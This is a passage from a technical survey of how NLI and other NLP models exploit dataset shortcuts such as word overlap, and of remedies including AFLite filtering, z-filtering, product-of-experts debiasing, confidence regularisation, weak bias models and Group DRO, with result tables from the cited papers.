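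The smaller size of the filtered dataset explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, since a random subset of the same size lowered its score by only about 4 points. But the drop does not measure how much RoBERTa had relied on shortcuts. AFLite keeps the examples that classifiers using RoBERTa's own vectors tend to get wrong, so a lower score is almost inevitable.

The fall in human accuracy suggests that the filter also removed examples that were easy for good reasons. In one deleted pair, the premise described a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis was "A man smiles." Readers get this right by understanding it, even though a model may rely on word overlap. The pairs that AFLite kept tend to need more inference, such as concluding that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight.

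For the second use, they kept 182,000 filtered pairs and tested the trained model on other datasets. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Heuristic | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

The model did better when trained on a third of the data than on all of it, even though the filter was not designed to target word overlap. However, the results leave out the entailed pairs, and a bias towards "non-entailment" could explain some of the gain, since the filtered data contains many more neutral pairs than contradictions. The constituent result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

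Filtering made less difference on broader tests. Compared with training on all of SNLI, training on the filtered set changed accuracy by less than two points on stress tests with distracting phrases or typing errors, and lowered it from 72.6% to 69.9% on questions about who did what to whom. On ANLI, where the models also trained on each round's own examples, filtering raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round but by less than three points in the other two.

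### A test for single words

AFLite does not identify the cue that made an example easy. *Competency Problems* offers a way to find such cues one word at a time. Under its strict view, even "amazing" in a film review is an artifact if it predicts the label, because the word can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences. The test compares p̂, the share of a word's n occurrences that fall under one label, with p₀, the share expected if the word carried no information:

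z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose a word occurs 900 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and 450 of those occurrences are in contradictions. Then p̂ = 1/2, p₀ = 1/3, and the standard error is √((1/3 × 2/3)/900), or about 0.0157. Dividing the difference of 0.167 by the standard error gives a z of about 10.6. Because SNLI has about 28,000 different words, the paper sets a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5.

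The statistic combines how strongly a word predicts a label with how often the word occurs. "Nobody", which occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, has a z of about 10.2. A word that occurs only six times, always with the same label, has a z of 3.5 and does not count as an artifact. A word with 90,000 occurrences would have a z of 10.6 if 35% of them had the same label. A high z is therefore strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be weak. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to".

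To test whether models use these words, the researchers trained a classifier on SNLI and then gave it single words as inputs. Its probability of "entailment" was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for entailment than for the 50 with the lowest. The differences for contradiction and neutral were 12.5 and 7.9 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so these effects may differ in full sentences.

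Collecting more data from the same source does not solve the problem. The paper models a biased writer as someone who thinks of balanced examples but, with probability r, rejects any that pair a certain word with an unexpected label. With two labels, the word then has the expected label in 1/(2 − r) of cases. For r = 0.2, this is 56%, regardless of dataset size. The z-statistic would be about 1.1 after 100 occurrences of the word and 11 after 10,000, so artifacts are easier to detect in a larger dataset.

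Filtering does reduce these correlations between words and labels. In SNLI pairs on which a model's confidence had varied during training, far fewer words passed the threshold than in a random sample of the same size. But filtering also discards whole examples because of a single feature. It could remove nearly every example containing "nobody", leaving the model little chance to learn what the word means. Methods that down-weight easy examples in the loss keep them in the training data.

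### Generating new pairs and filtering them

Generating new examples can make up for deleted ones. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to match. They also trained it to avoid hypotheses that did not fit the label. A RoBERTa model trained on the original dataset then rejected pairs when it had low confidence in their labels. Most rejected pairs were ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. However, this check could also remove valid counterexamples to a shortcut, because a model that relies on the shortcut will have little confidence in them.

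The next step, z-filtering, uses features beyond single words, including word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, word overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. The algorithm adds examples in batches. Before each batch, it calculates z for every feature in the data accepted so far and lists the features most strongly tied to each label. It then rejects any new example with a feature listed for its own label. For example, if "nobody" is listed for contradiction, the filter rejects new contradictions that contain the word but still accepts entailed pairs that contain it.

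At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the pairs from a GPT-2 generator trained on SNLI, because the generator had learned the dataset's cues along with the task. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further on examples the filter accepted and penalized it for producing the words that caused rejections. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on different versions of MNLI.

| Training data | Pairs | MNLI | Hard part of MNLI | HANS |
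|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 383,000 | 83.9 | 76.4 | 54.4 |
| Original MNLI and filtered new pairs | 744,000 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| Filtered MNLI and filtered new pairs | 744,000 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 |

Filtering the original pairs as well raised the HANS score by another 5 points but lowered the MNLI score by about 2 points. The 13-point gain over ordinary training is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 3.5 points for the best version. A larger RoBERTa model, trained on the original data plus new pairs, improved only from 75.7% to 78.7%, about one standard deviation. These are overall HANS scores, so they can't be compared with the 59.6% that Wu and colleagues list for AFLite, which matches the average of AFLite's scores on non-entailed pairs alone.

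The filter directly targeted hypothesis-only predictions, so the improvement on the hard part of MNLI is not evidence that the benefit transfers to an unrelated cue. On other tests, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1% for one set of logical inferences but hardly changed for a set of stress tests.

### Why balancing cannot remove every shortcut

Z-filtering can only balance the features on its list, and a model may use combinations that are not on it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with a tiny sentiment dataset:

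| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so every word has a z of zero. But a model can still get all four examples right by memorising the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and could only guess the label of "good" on its own.

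Balancing word pairs too would leave nothing to learn, because the label in this dataset depends entirely on the combination of the two words. It would mean adding "very good" as a negative example, "not good" as a positive one, and so on. The same applies to longer texts once the balancing covers every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations while keeping enough signal.

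They also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People often leave out context, and readers fill the gap with reasonable defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. If gifts were equally likely to make people happy or unhappy in the training data, the model would learn that the default carries no information.

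This is a strong argument against trying to remove every correlation, but a weaker one against targeting a known shortcut. Making MNLI less predictable from word overlap doesn't require balancing all combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm. A balanced dataset can also preserve knowledge that depends on context. For example, it could remove the general link between Joe Biden and the US presidency but keep the link for 2022. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that the text often lacks the relevant context.

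The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. *Competency Problems* accepts that "amazing" is a useful feature for a system that only has to classify film reviews accurately. Its stricter standard is for judging whether a model understands how language expresses sentiment. A statistical filter cannot determine which aim applies. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) note in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of problems with machine learning datasets, that people still have to work out what is wrong with the examples such methods flag.

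Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest adding more examples of contexts that change a word's effect, such as negation and sarcasm. They also suggest letting models decline to answer and replacing large training sets with a few examples. Replacing the training set does not reliably prevent shortcuts, since adding examples to the prompt made GPT-3 less sensitive to the premise in NLI.

### Filtered benchmarks

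Filtering a test set is meant to make the test harder for models that rely on shortcuts. Unlike filtering training data, it does not change the models. SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), which ask a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, used an earlier form of adversarial filtering. A language model wrote many wrong endings for each passage, and the filter kept those that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the real one.

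WinoGrande, by contrast, removes whole questions. Each question asks which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by other workers. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to fine-tune the model that produces the vectors, and AFLite cut the remaining 47,000 to 12,282. One deleted question was about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can solve this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the positive word "loved", a pattern that would not show up in counts of individual words. The deleted questions remained available as training data. People scored 94% on the finished test, and the best model at the time scored 79.1%.

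According to Schwartz and Stanovsky, the best scores on adversarially filtered datasets rose quickly, from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, mostly within a year or two. They describe this as an arms race in which each new generation of models leads to more aggressive filtering.

Scores on a filtered test also depend on the model used to filter it. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 62.6% on SNLI filtered with its own vectors, 71.4% when the vectors came from BERT, and 78.9% when they came from an older model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter the test sets of four datasets. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering,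 and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

The ranking of the models changed with the filter, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used that same model. The stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on questions without a clear answer. Phang and colleagues recommend never using a filtered test to judge the model that filtered it.

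Recent studies suggest that older filtered benchmarks no longer test what their designers intended. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. The model found implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats in a car. It found language errors in the wrong endings of 69% of the questions and in the right endings of 24%. The original GPT wrote the wrong endings, and later models could use its mistakes to rule them out.

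When Chizhov and colleagues removed the passage and left only the endings, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. This does not prove that the models ignored the passage in those cases, because they could have used it when it was there and still reached the same answer without it. Accuracy is clearer evidence. Gemma 3 12B scored 79% with the passage and 65% without it, when guessing would give 25%. On WinoGrande, it scored 59% with the question and 50% without it, which is the level of guessing. Removing the question is a much weaker test on WinoGrande because the answer options are mostly single words, which contain little information on their own.

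In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions so that the gap came at the end, and removed 82 they considered invalid. All ten models they compared, released between 2022 and 2024, did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation of the original questions had little effect on performance. The drop may overstate the models' reliance on wording, because moving the gap also changed the scoring. For the original questions, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the words after the gap, but for the paraphrases they compared the probabilities of the two answers.

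## Training against a model that knows only the shortcut

Filtering deletes the examples whose labels a simple classifier can guess. Researchers can instead keep every example and use the classifier during training, so that the main model gains little by learning what the classifier has already learned. The classifier is called a bias-only model because it is given, or can learn, only the shortcut. Three research groups published versions of this idea in 2019.

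He et al. compared training against a shortcut-only model with deleting the examples that such a model gets right. They removed every MNLI pair that a hypothesis-only BERT classified correctly and trained another BERT on the rest. Its MNLI accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. When they kept all the pairs and trained against the same hypothesis-only model, accuracy was 84.3%.

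### Product of experts, step by step

The basic method is called product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied it to word overlap in MNLI as follows:

1. Train a bias-only model on features that describe the cue. Theirs was a small linear classifier with five features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise.
2. Freeze this model and calculate b, its probabilities for the three labels, for each training example.
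3. Give the full example to the main model, which produces its own probabilities p. Add the logarithms of the two and normalise: p̂ = softmax(log p + log b). This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to one.
4. Calculate the usual loss on the combined probability of the correct label y, −log p̂_y, and update only the main model.
5. After training, discard the bias-only model and use p alone.

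The gradient shows why this works. Each update raises the correct label's logit, the main model's raw score for that label, in proportion to 1 − p̂_y. In ordinary training, this pull would be 1 − p_y. The table gives the pull for a main model that is undecided between three labels and for one that already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9.

| Bias-only model's probabilities | Pull, main model undecided | Pull, main model at 0.9 |
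|---|---|---|
| Equal for all labels | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 for the correct label | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 for the correct label, 0.9 for a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.51 |

When the bias-only model assigns equal probabilities, the pull is the same as in ordinary training. If the cue points to the right answer, the example exerts little pull on an undecided main model. If the cue points to the wrong answer, the pull rises to 0.95. It is still 0.51 once the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, because the bias-only model's error keeps the combined probability down to 0.49. The few hundred MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic therefore influence training much more than they ordinarily would.

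He and colleagues arrived at the same loss by a different route, which they call residual fitting. The main model learns whatever has to be added to the bias-only model's scores to get the right answer. Apart from a constant, training maximises

log p_y − log Σ_k b_k p_k

for each example. The first term is the ordinary objective, and the second penalises the main model for favouring the same labels as the bias-only model.

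The method needs some training examples in which the cue is wrong. He et al. added a prefix to SNLI hypotheses that revealed the label in training but was random in the test. When the prefix revealed 90% of the training labels, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained against a hypothesis-only classifier lost at most about 5. When it revealed every label, the bias-only model was always right, so the main model received no gradient, and both kinds of model performed at chance on the test.

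### Learned-mixin and its entropy term

Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the cue x_b and the rest of the input x_r are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(y|x_r) · p(y|x_b) / p(y).

The bias-only model provides p(y|x_b), and p(y) is constant when the labels are equally common, so it can be ignored. For the product of the two models' probabilities to be correct, the main model has to learn p(y|x_r), the prediction without the cue.

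Clark and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test what happens when this assumption fails. They put a token at the start of each MNLI hypothesis and a marker at the end. For 80% of the training examples, the token usually matched the label, and for the rest it was random. The marker indicated which group an example belonged to, but the bias-only model received only the token. The main model learned to detect when the token was random and lower its score for the label the token indicated, which cancelled out the bias-only model's mistake. When used alone on the random-token examples, the main model was therefore biased against that label, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it about 33%.

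Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much the bias-only model should count for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b), with g(x) = softplus(w · h)

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer, w is a learned vector, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) keeps g positive. On the synthetic data, g was close to zero when the token was random and about 1.9 otherwise. Accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain product, 63.2% for ordinary training, and 78.9% for a model trained without the bias.

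However, the main model can also learn the cue and set g to zero everywhere, which amounts to ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add the penalty λH(softmax(g(x) log b)) to the loss, where H is entropy and λ sets the penalty's strength. Entropy is highest when g is zero, because the probabilities are then equal, so the penalty favours values of g that give the bias-only model some influence. In one reading comprehension experiment, the average g was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

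### Focal loss and confidence regularisation

Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the bias-only model and the main model at the same time. Besides product of experts, they propose the debiased focal loss:

−(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

With γ set to 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.90 when that probability is 0.05. Unlike product of experts, this loss never gives an example more weight than it would have in ordinary training.

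The loss also uses only one number from the bias-only model, the probability b_y of the correct label. This is a disadvantage when a cue rules out one label without choosing between the other two, because b_y is then about 0.5 for nearly every example and the weights are almost uniform. Clark and colleagues tested a simpler version of the loss, equivalent to γ = 1, on such a cue. It reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for product of experts and 68.1% for ordinary training.

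The weights also need to depend on the correct label. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) reduces an example's weight whenever a hypothesis-only model is confident, even if that model is wrong. Despite the title, this is a form of reweighting, and it gives less weight to the counterexamples that product of experts emphasises. On SNLI, it only reduced the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%.

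Confidence regularisation, which Utama and colleagues introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the target instead of the weight. They first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT, and record its probabilities t for each example. They then soften these according to β, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

S_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β)

A new BERT learns to reproduce S, using the loss −Σ_j S_j log p_j. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. If β is 0.05, the target for the correct label is 0.89, almost unchanged. If β is 0.9, the target falls to 0.40, with 0.30 for each of the others. The correct label still has the highest target, so the loss favors the right answer without rewarding high confidence in it.

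### Results on HANS and MNLI

The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over four to eight runs on HANS. The bias-only model used word-overlap features in each case.

| Method | HANS, ordinary | HANS, debiased | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 64.0 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
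| Learned-mixin with entropy term (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 66.2 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Product of experts (Mahabadi and colleagues) | 61.9 | 66.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Debiased focal loss (Mahabadi and colleagues) | 61.9 | 69.3 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Confidence regularisation (Utama and colleagues) | 61.1 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

These models were never trained on HANS-like sentences, so they could not have improved by recognising templates, as a model trained on added counterexamples might. But the bias-only models' features closely match the heuristics that HANS tests.

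The averages hide large differences between entailed and non-entailed pairs. The next table breaks down Clark and colleagues' results for BERT.

| HANS pairs | Ordinary | Product of experts | Learned-mixin with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entailed** | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 96 | 54 | 92 |
| Subsequence | 100 | 69 | 98 |
| Constituent | 99 | 71 | 98 |
| **Non-entailed** | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 49 | 81 | 65 |
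| Subsequence | 8 | 63 | 13 |
| Constituent | 22 | 69 | 30 |

Product of experts lowered the model's average over entailed and non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 73% to 68%, because the model now rejected almost half of the valid inferences. The higher HANS score came entirely from the other two heuristics, whose averages rose from 54% to 66% and from 61% to 70%. Learned-mixin with the entropy term raised the lexical overlap average to 78% with little loss on entailed pairs, but had much less effect on subsequences.

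Success on HANS did not always extend to other tests of the same cue. He and colleagues also used the older word overlap challenge set, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. Training BERT against hand-crafted overlap features greatly improved its F1 score for non-entailed HANS pairs, but on the older set its F1 for entailment fell from 19 to 15. They suspect that the added phrase disturbs models in ways unrelated to overlap. It is therefore uncertain whether debiasing transfers even to new wordings of the same cue, the kind of transfer closest to the training data.

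A model's behaviour can also improve while the cue remains in its representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that debiasing makes the cue easier to extract.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary examples

A common criticism is that these methods reduce accuracy on data like the training set. Some loss is expected because the cue does help there, but product of experts also reduces how much the main model learns from easy examples. Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, while the main model gives it 0.2 and a wrong label 0.6. The combined probability of the correct label is still 0.82, so the main model's mistake adds little to the training loss. At test time, the main model is used without the bias-only model and gets the example wrong.

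Utama and colleagues confirmed that most of the lost accuracy was on examples the bias-only model could solve. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, MNLI accuracy recovered, but performance on HANS became poor again.

This training lowers accuracy more for less capable models. He et al. trained three models against a bias-only model that uses the words of both sentences but not their order. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.1%, while that of the decomposable attention model, which also ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. The bias-only model had already learned much of what the decomposable attention model could learn.

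Confidence regularisation answers this criticism most directly, since it matched the HANS gain of product of experts without lowering MNLI accuracy. It also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing the average gap from 9.0 to 5.4 points. But about 40% of the method's HANS gain comes from a step that uses no information about word overlap. When Utama and colleagues trained a new BERT on the teacher's probabilities without softening them, its HANS score still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%.

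The method works less well when most of the training data fits the shortcut. Utama and colleagues also trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions from Quora and tested it on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, duplicates | 88.4 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
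| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 | 19.8 |

On the Quora data, confidence regularisation preserved more of the original accuracy mainly because it changed the model less. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the Quora training pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI, so many of the softened targets were close to uniform and gave the model little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data raised overall PAWS accuracy to 77% with confidence regularisation and 72% with ordinary training, so changing the loss and adding counterexamples can complement each other.

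### Dependence on the chosen cue

Researchers have to choose the bias-only model's inputs, and correcting for one cue may not help with another. Mahabadi and colleagues tested this by training BERT against a hypothesis-only model, an overlap model, or both. When they used both, they multiplied the three models' probabilities. The hard subset of MNLI contains the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

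| Bias-only model | Hard part of MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Word overlap | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Each repair worked mainly on its own cue, with almost no transfer to unrelated cues. HANS accuracy fell after hypothesis-only debiasing, which could be a sign of cue substitution, but the fall was smaller than the 1.9-point standard deviation of the ordinary runs. Using both bias-only models improved both scores, which suggests that known cues can be handled together if each has its own model.

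Results for BERT from He and colleagues seem to contradict this. Training against a hypothesis-only model raised BERT's F1 on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 8 to 80, while training against overlap features raised it to 71. But the hypothesis-only method barely helped their two older models, raising F1 from 3 to 11 for ESIM and from 0.5 to 2 for decomposable attention. The training schedule may partly explain the BERT result, since the debiased models trained for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four. BERT's scores on these pairs also vary widely between runs, and each figure in the comparison is a single score without a standard deviation.

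The match between the cue and the test also matters in reading comprehension. The misleading sentences in Adversarial SQuAD share many words with the question. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model scored sentences by this overlap, and learned-mixin with the entropy term then raised F1 from 42.5 to 48.3. When they excluded numbers and pronouns from the overlap, because the misleading sentences never repeat those from the question, F1 reached 51.8. The larger gain therefore depended on knowing how the test was built. F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

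Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether their methods help on naturally different data. They trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets. Both methods did better than ordinary training on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, but not on the two MNLI test sets, which have similar artifacts to SNLI. They chose the strength of debiasing separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from it. Ordinary training had no equivalent setting, so some of the smaller gains may come from this tuning.

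### Weak models in place of a named cue

If shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, a weak enough model should learn mostly shortcuts. Such a model could replace the hand-built bias-only model, so nobody would have to specify the shortcuts.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) created their weak model by training another BERT on just 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes. The repetition makes the model confident, which matters because an uncertain bias-only model hardly affects the combined probabilities. They trained ten such models on different samples and checked them against two known cues. The models scored 79% to 85% on examples that overlap features alone could solve, and 56% to 59% on the rest. For hypothesis-only cues, the figures were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The weak models had therefore picked up both cues consistently,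 apart from one run that failed to learn anything.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limit the size of the model instead. They train TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with 110 million in the main BERT model, on all of MNLI. It reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI but gets only 0.4% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. They also examine 1,000 training examples that it gets confidently wrong. The two best-known cues account for most of these mistakes. In 43% of the examples, the model predicts contradiction when the hypothesis contains a negation, and in another 43%, it predicts entailment when the two sentences share at least five words.

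Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that weak models should not choose between three labels at once. The three probabilities must sum to one, so a model that detects no cues for entailment or contradiction assigns high probability to "neutral" by default. A neutral example can then appear to contain a shortcut when it does not. Jeon and colleagues instead train three small yes/no classifiers, one per label, emphasising examples from which each can learn its own label's cues. They then train the main model against all three.

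All the debiased models in the next table use product of experts.

| Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sanh and colleagues) | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| Hand-built overlap model (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples (Utama and colleagues) | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| The same, with annealing | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| The same, with the ordinary loss added | 83.3 | 67.9 |
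| Three yes/no classifiers (Jeon and colleagues) | 82.7 | 72.6 |

The weak models did about as well on HANS as the hand-built one, and the yes/no classifiers did better. Compared with three ordinary weak models, the classifiers raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 41% to 52% and lowered it on entailed pairs only from 94.5% to 93.5%, so their advantage does not come from a general shift towards "non-entailment". But most of the gain was on lexical overlap, and accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs was still only 26%.

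Debiasing with a weak model that captures several cues may also transfer better than debiasing against a single named cue. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularisation on four other NLI datasets. When they targeted word overlap, accuracy rose by more than a point on two datasets and fell by about half a point on the other two. When they used the weak model, accuracy rose on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. The advantage is modest, since several of these changes are below one point.

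### When the weak model learns too much

A weak model trained on real examples learns some of the task along with the shortcuts. Product of experts cannot separate the two, so it makes the main model less likely to learn either. This probably explains why MNLI accuracy fell further with the weak models of Utama and colleagues and of Sanh and colleagues than with the hand-built model.

Sanh and colleagues measured the effect by using progressively larger weak models. As the weak model grew, performance on HANS improved up to a point while MNLI accuracy fell. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model reached its best score on the non-entailed HANS pairs, 97%, but got only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI right, which is worse than guessing.

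There are several ways to return some of the lost signal to the main model. Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3. Utama and colleagues use annealing, which gradually weakens the bias-only model by raising its probabilities to a power α and renormalising them, with α falling steadily from 1 to 0.8 during training. Both methods recovered some MNLI accuracy but lost one or two points on HANS. If α falls to zero, the last part of training is ordinary training, and in the Quora experiments the model went back to relying on the shortcut.

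Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, found that first training a fairly capable weaker model and then freezing it always gave poor results, sometimes close to guessing. They instead trained the weaker model together with the stronger one, using a loss that adds a small term for the weaker model's own error to the pair's combined error. This encourages the weaker model to learn the simple patterns and leaves the complex ones to the stronger model.

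To keep the weaker and stronger models from learning the same thing, the method fits the last layer of each model to predict the label by itself, and only then combines their predictions. Any information that both models contain then counts twice and makes the combination overconfident, so training tends to remove it from one of them. The method improved accuracy on all the out-of-distribution tests in the paper, including by 10 points on answering questions about images. It still assumes that shortcuts are simple and valid reasoning is complex. If a simple pattern is also valid, such as "How many" questions needing a number as the answer, the stronger model may fail to learn it.

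### Tuning and variation between runs

Several of these methods have a setting that controls how strongly they debias, and the best value depends on data that researchers are not supposed to have seen. Clark and colleagues used the test sets to choose the strength of their entropy penalty, settling on 0.03 for HANS and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD, and acknowledged this as an important caveat. When Utama and colleagues reused 0.03 with a hypothesis-only model, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.5%. Mahabadi and colleagues raised their result from 69.3% to 72.0% by choosing γ according to its HANS score.

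Jeon and colleagues concede that tuning without information about the bias is still an open problem, and they used a different setting for each of their three language tasks. Other work offers partial answers. The debiased focal loss did well with its default setting, and confidence regularisation has no equivalent setting to tune. Utama and colleagues used only the training data for their weak models, looking for 60% to 70% accuracy on training examples the models had not seen, with more than 90% of predictions made at a confidence above 0.9. Clark and colleagues' joint method uses one setting for every task, though they chose it with examples from the same sources as the test sets.

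HANS scores vary too much between runs to rank these methods reliably. Gains of 5 to 8 points over ordinary training are fairly secure, since the standard deviation in these experiments was mostly between 1 and 3 points. But product of experts with overlap features scored 66.3%, 67.9% and 69.2% in three papers, a range as wide as most of the differences between methods.

Debiasing can also make training less stable. Across six runs, Sanh and colleagues' ordinary BERT got 98.1% of the entailed HANS pairs right, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When trained using product of experts with TinyBERT, it averaged 81.1%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Clark and colleagues also saw high variance with BERT, and suspected that combining two models made it worse. Their simplest alternative, which weights each example by 1 − b_y, scored 69.2% on HANS, higher than any of their combined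 models.

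## Reweighting examples and erasing the cue from representations

Researchers who can identify the cue can group the training data by cue and label, then reweight the examples without a bias-only model. Erasure methods leave the examples unchanged and remove the cue from the vectors a model computes for them.

### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group of examples currently has the highest:

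min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i∈g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied this to MNLI, using six groups defined by the label and whether the sentence pair contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailed pairs with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

At first, Group DRO barely improved BERT's accuracy on its worst group, which was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with Group DRO. A large model can fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all six groups and leaves no worst group to emphasise. The model still makes more mistakes on new examples from the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before BERT fitted the data so closely, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO. Group DRO lowered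 average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

Group DRO requires a cue annotation for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) requires group labels only for a small validation set. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, with some regularisation, then trains a second model with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The method assumes that these errors are mostly examples where the cue misleads, but they also include mislabelled and unusually difficult examples.

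### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes much less of the model. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training already produces useful features alongside the cue, and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight. They therefore freeze the rest of the network and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which the cue does not predict the label. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this as a logistic regression on the frozen network's output vectors, using equal numbers of examples from each group.

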